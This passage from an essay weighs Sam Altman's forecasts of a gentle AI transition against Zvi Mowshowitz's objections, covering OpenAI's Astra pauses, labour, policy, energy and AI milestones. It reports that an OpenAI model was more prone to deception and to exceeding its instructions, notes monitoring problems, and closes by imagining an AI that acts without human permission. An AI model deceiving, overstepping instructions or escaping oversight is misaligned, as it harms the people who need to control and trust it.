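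*Our principles*, published the same month, partly fills the gap between the two steps, since Altman now expects to have to stop at times until serious alignment problems are "sufficiently solved". But he doesn't say who would judge what is sufficient or what would trigger a stop. His last principle, adaptability, explicitly reserves the right to change course, as The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* notes.

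In late July more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking for the means to slow AI development if necessary. Willison (2026) lists OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signers. Mowshowitz endorsed the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and said it noticeably raised his hope that humanity would survive. OpenAI also endorsed it, saying that the world may at some point need to pace AI progress. Altman didn't sign, which Mowshowitz thought was helpful because Altman's name might have made the letter less effective.

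In August, OpenAI then paused parts of the development of Astra, its newest model, because of concerns about cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said this might be the first public case of a leading AI company slowing a model for that reason. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it described the model as the "most aligned" available. Mowshowitz doubted this in *GPT-6 Astra*, asking how the company defined "aligned" and pointing to severe problems with monitoring the model.

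On 28 September OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a decision that Ray (2026) attributes to safety in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* had listed staying within its authorised scope among GPT-6 Astra's improvements, but this improvement did not last into the next version. This is some evidence for Mowshowitz's view that fixes to present systems may not carry over to later ones, though OpenAI's tests did catch the problem before release.

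By then, Jackson notes, OpenAI was also calling for companies to "pace" AI development, which is close to what Altman had told the interviewer in 2023. It's hard to say how far his own views had moved, because the public mood had changed as well. *AI #185*, one of Mowshowitz's news roundups from September, describes people finally saying openly that AI might kill everyone, and members of Congress proposing to ban superintelligence. Caution had also become politically useful. Still, cancelling a flagship product is a far bigger sacrifice than writing an essay, and Altman, as Mowshowitz's February post describes him, would not have made it.

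But it would not satisfy Mowshowitz. He had argued on Cognitive Revolution that delaying public releases is the wrong way to slow down, since a company can keep using an unreleased model to build the next one. He wants limits on training runs and on the computing power available to unreleased models. OpenAI's pauses in development come closer to this than the cancelled release does. Jackson gives the company credit for both, but argues that a private company should not be the one to decide whether a potentially dangerous model reaches the public. Altman had written in April of working with governments at such moments, but OpenAI seems to have made its September decision alone.

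## Would the transition be as smooth as Altman says?

Even if OpenAI solves alignment, people will have to adapt to the change. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman expects this to feel "impressive but manageable". He writes that progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, but "it's one smooth curve". He thinks people can adapt to almost anything. They found new work after the industrial revolution, and he expects them to find new things to do and want this time too. He also thinks people have a lasting advantage over AI, because they naturally care about what other people think and do, and don't care very much about machines.

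Altman's best evidence is the recent past. He asks readers to think back to 2020, when a prediction of something close to AGI by 2025 would have sounded wild, and to compare that with what the five years were actually like. The challenge is fair, since hundreds of millions of people started talking to a machine and mostly carried on with their lives. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, a newsletter post from June 2025, is sympathetic to the "gentle" thesis for a related reason, that important technologies have usually taken a long time to get from the laboratory to the wider economy. The post reports no sign of a short timeline in economic data, business adoption or financial markets.

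### Why the calm proves little

Mowshowitz is willing to assume that the takeoff has started, and calls the quiet so far the "calm before the storm". He says the world won't look weird until superintelligence is built. He thinks people miss the point when they answer warnings about the singularity by saying it hasn't hit anyone hard yet, because it hasn't happened yet.

Mowshowitz also thinks today's AI could already be disrupting life more than it is. People could be using it for far more fraud, spam and useful work, and he thinks they aren't because they don't know what is possible and haven't got round to it.

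As Altman says of the AI curve, any exponential looks steep ahead and flat behind, wherever you stand on it. If something doubles every year, each year adds about as much as all the earlier years combined. The shape of the curve therefore can't tell us whether people will cope with the next stretch of it. Retraining a worker or passing a law takes years. If AI did a decade's worth of research in a month, as Altman imagines, it would do 240 years' worth in the two years a legislature might spend on a bill.

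The curve may not stay exponential, either. Altman and Pachocki (2026) write in *Built for broad benefit* that AI doing AI research will determine the pace of progress within a few years. The growth rate could then rise, which would make 2020 to 2025 a poor guide to what follows. In November 2026, Mowshowitz (2026) listed a METR report on the acceleration of AI research among the week's three big stories in *AI #194*.

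### What people can't adapt to

Mowshowitz agrees that people can adapt to many things, but says that they can't adapt to decapitation or to losing the resources they need to live, and that they can't adapt enough to compete with something sufficiently more capable than they are. Altman wrote that people can adapt to "almost anything", which Mowshowitz shortens to "anything". Restoring "almost" doesn't fix Altman's argument, because Altman never says what the exceptions are.

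The same problem affects the comparison with the industrial revolution. Earlier tools made people more capable, and this gave them new things to do. Mowshowitz replies that the AI Altman describes would be more capable than the people, so if a new kind of job appeared, an AI would do that one too. A weaver who lost out to the power loom could look for work that no machine could do. Altman's precedent is reassuring only if such work still exists. (It wasn't especially gentle at the time, and historians still argue about how much British workers gained in the first half-century.)

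Some of that work will probably exist. Mowshowitz makes an exception for things that don't count unless a human does them, which is close to Altman's point about people caring for other people, although he doesn't quote that passage. How much work this covers is unclear. Many patients may want a human nurse, but they need money to pay one. Altman's premise that people don't care much about machines also looks doubtful already, since some users still want the flattering GPT-4o back.

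Mowshowitz's joke that Altman is only forecasting that people will be alive in the 2030s is weaker than these arguments. The joke depends on leaving out the paragraph where Altman says we are about to find out how far beyond human-level intelligence AI can go. With that paragraph included, Altman is claiming that family life and lakes will survive while nearly everything around them is transformed, which is more interesting and much harder to picture. Elsewhere in the reply, Mowshowitz asks whether there is "an actual model of what this world looks like", and Altman's essay doesn't contain one.

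### Chess, doctors and the "merge"

Altman expects some people to "plug in" to AI through brain–computer interfaces, and writes that "the merge happens slowly". If people become partly AI, they might not have to compete with it.

Mowshowitz answers with the history of chess. At first humans beat computers. Then computers beat humans, but for a short time a human working with a computer could still beat a computer alone. After that the human added nothing. People still play chess against each other, but only unplugged, because otherwise the computers would be the ones playing. He expects other work to go the same way. Refusing to plug in would be like refusing to own a phone, but you would also be competing with AI for your job. If the AI does the job better by itself, plugging in gains you little.

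The chess history is broadly right. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any mix of people and machines, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Today the rules of international correspondence chess let players consult programs freely, and at the top level nearly every game is a draw, so whatever the humans contribute is rarely enough to win. Chess also shows that smooth progress doesn't always feel smooth. The programs improved fairly steadily for decades, but the best humans went from beating them to having no chance within about ten years.

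Mowshowitz says diagnosis is going the same way, and that a doctor who rejects the AI's opinion is "arguably already a net negative". Two randomised trials are relevant, though both used GPT-4, a model that developers have long surpassed. Ethan Goh and colleagues reported the first in *JAMA Network Open* in 2024. Fifty doctors worked through written cases, and those with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, against 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it. This supports Mowshowitz, because access to GPT-4 barely improved the doctors' scores even though the model did much better alone.

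The second trial, which an overlapping team published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, is less favourable to him. It tested doctors on managing a patient's care, which requires weighing risks and preferences as well as finding the right answer. This time GPT-4 helped the doctors, who did about as well with it as it did alone, so they neither measurably improved on its performance nor harmed it. Both trials also gave everyone a tidy written case, whereas a real doctor first has to get the story from the patient. "Arguably" seems about right for diagnosis but too strong for medicine as a whole.

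The chess analogy may also be misleading because everyone agrees on what counts as winning at chess. In most work, somebody has to decide what to aim for, and Altman and Pachocki say a key long-term role for people will be "deciding what is worth doing". This is the best reply to the analogy, but it describes a person instructing an AI, not merging with one, and it assumes the AI will still follow instructions.

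### "Frog and Toad"

At a summit in February 2025, OpenAI gave a different answer, presenting the choice between AI that complements workers and AI that replaces them as a matter of design. Mowshowitz attacked this in the section of his February post headed "Frog and Toad (or There Is No Plan)". He says a developer can choose which kind of agent to build, as long as it stays in control of what it builds. But others can choose differently, and he argues that anyone who keeps a human involved will lose badly to a rival who doesn't, which is the same pressure that drives gradual disempowerment. He asks whether Altman plans to take over the world to stop everybody else from building the other kind. Mowshowitz would welcome international coordination on this, but says OpenAI would then have to call for it.

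His argument works best in the cases that matter most, where a person and an AI together no longer do better than the AI alone. Until then, companies will keep the person without needing a design principle. The principle only makes a difference once the person has become a net expense, and then competitors have a reason to drop it. Rules that keep a human in place could still preserve the choice, but it would be made by whoever can set rules for the whole market rather than by the designers. Altman's own example in *Three Observations*, a million virtual junior engineers, also sounds much more like replacement.

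By June 2026 Altman had conceded much of this. He and Jakub Pachocki write that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want" and that it would be dangerous as well as unfulfilling. They admit that the incentives of commercial and national competition are "hard to escape", and want an international organisation that could help the world slow frontier development when necessary, which is the call for coordination Mowshowitz had asked for.

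Yet the first goal on their list is an automated AI researcher. They expect AI systems to be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028, alongside its staff. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* contrasts this with OpenAI's stated October 2025 goal of full automation, and leaves open whether the company changed its mind for technical or social reasons. If the technology was behind schedule, OpenAI is keeping human researchers because it still needs them, and its principle against automating everything has not yet been tested.

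### Who would enforce a new social contract?

Altman expects a richer world to consider new policies, and the journalist Matthew Yglesias wished that he and others would say which ones.

Mowshowitz defends Altman's vagueness partly because he thinks naming a painful trade-off too early only invites attack. He adds that the world can't adopt these policies until it is richer. If people get rich and stay in control, they can have the discussion then, with help from superintelligence.

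He also doubts that people could demand or enforce a social contract at all in a world with superintelligence, which seriously weakens this defence. He doesn't spell out why, but the usual reasoning is that rulers and owners have to bargain with ordinary people because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can fill all of those roles, that need disappears. Mowshowitz expects that the elite in a very rich world would choose to treat poorer people rather well, but nothing would force them to.

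If he is right, waiting is a mistake, because workers have more bargaining power now than they will have later. Altman partly recognised this in *Three Observations*, where he wrote that the balance between capital and labour "may require early intervention". In June he described a social contract that changes gradually over a few decades, which is hard to reconcile with his earlier statement.

Yglesias got his answer ten months later, when OpenAI published *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* in April 2026. The paper proposes creating a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a share of AI-driven growth, and shifting taxation towards capital. Cash payments, retraining and wage insurance would expand automatically once disruption passed a set threshold. OpenAI also wants more jobs in care, education and community services, which fits Altman's view that people will go on wanting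 other people. A government could start on most of these proposals before superintelligence arrives, so it was wrong to claim that nobody can discuss such policies until the world is richer.

The other half of Mowshowitz's defence held up better. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a 'New Deal'*, reported that critics called the ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism", but they were attacking OpenAI's motives more than any particular trade-off. OpenAI had received more than 400 responses by June, according to its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), so it did at least start the conversation it kept asking for.

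### The energy bill for 2035

In February, Mowshowitz accused Altman of promising "physically impossible" futures. The promise easiest to test is that anyone in 2035 should be able to call on the intellectual capacity of everyone in 2025. Suppose that a machine needs about 20 watts to match one human brain, which is roughly what the brain itself uses:

One user: 8 × 10⁹ brains × 20 W = 1.6 × 10¹¹ W

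Everyone: 8 × 10⁹ users × 1.6 × 10¹¹ W ≈ 1.3 × 10²¹ W

Earth receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. Running this for everybody around the clock would take more than 7,000 times that much power, so on that reading Mowshowitz is right.

But Altman wrote "anyone", which needn't mean everyone at once. A single user would need 160 gigawatts, or about a twentieth of the world's present electricity. The factory Altman hopes for, which would produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure each week, would take about three years to equip that one person. Even if everyone shared the machines and used their allowance for only one second a day, average demand would be more than 700 times humanity's present energy use. If the machines were also a thousand times as efficient as brains, demand would drop below that present level.

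An equivalent capacity might not require eight billion simulated brains, since people spend a lot of thought on everyday tasks like finding lost items, or on working out what somebody else already knows. So "physically impossible" is too strong for what Altman wrote, but it would still be astonishing if more than a few people had anything like this by 2035.

In response to that sentence, Mowshowitz asked how humans could stay in control of such a world, what would happen when people set their unlimited geniuses to fight each other, and how many people "anyone" would turn out to include. He didn't bring up energy there.

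### How the dated forecasts have done

Altman's nearer predictions are easier to check. In June 2025 he wrote that agents doing real cognitive work had arrived and that writing computer code would never be the same. That was right, at least at the AI companies, whose engineers were clearly working faster by early 2026. His January forecast that agents might "materially change the output of companies" during 2025 also holds up at the AI companies. The evidence is weaker for other companies.

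Altman expected that systems able to work out novel insights would arrive in 2026. Mowshowitz called this a bold prediction, depending on what counts as a novel insight. The prediction had come true by May, when an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, The Decoder reported. In November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. It's hard to think of a definition of "novel insight" that would exclude both results.

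Altman forecast that robots that can do tasks in the real world would arrive in 2027. On 10 November 2026, Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, announced Google DeepMind's most capable model for controlling robots. The company's partners had tried it on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, where a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put each in the right container. One model kept track of the job while another moved the arms and hands. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), the robot succeeded 96% of the time, but Google did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long the trial lasted or how fast the robot worked.

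Altman worded his prediction loosely enough that this arguably fulfils it early. But if the 96% is per bracket, the robot makes a mistake about once in 25 brackets, which is a lot for a car factory. Sorting brackets is also far simpler than running the whole supply chain and building more robots, as the robots in his essay do. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post thought the real weirdness would begin when you call a plumber and five drones turn up with a plumbing snake, which doesn't happen yet.

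Altman has been right about what AI can do, but ordinary life has changed much less than the capabilities have. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) offer an explanation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They regard advanced AI as transformative, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects on society more than progress in capabilities will. A hospital, for example, can't change how it works in a weekend, even with very good software. They use the term technological determinism for the opposing view, that superintelligence will remove such bottlenecks, and say many AI chief executives express it. Altman seems to hold both views, since he writes of a decade of research done in a month and of daily life changing gradually.

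So far, their account fits the evidence better than Altman's smooth curve does. It also matches Mowshowitz's own explanation of the calm, that people haven't got round to using what they have. But they don't take a gentle outcome for granted as Altman does. He writes that society "is resilient", whereas Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and think institutions need serious reform. Mowshowitz would also worry that slow institutions only hold back an AI that has to work through them. Unlike a company that has to wait for a hospital to sign a contract, an AI that can earn its own money and run its own factories might not need the hospital's permission for anything.
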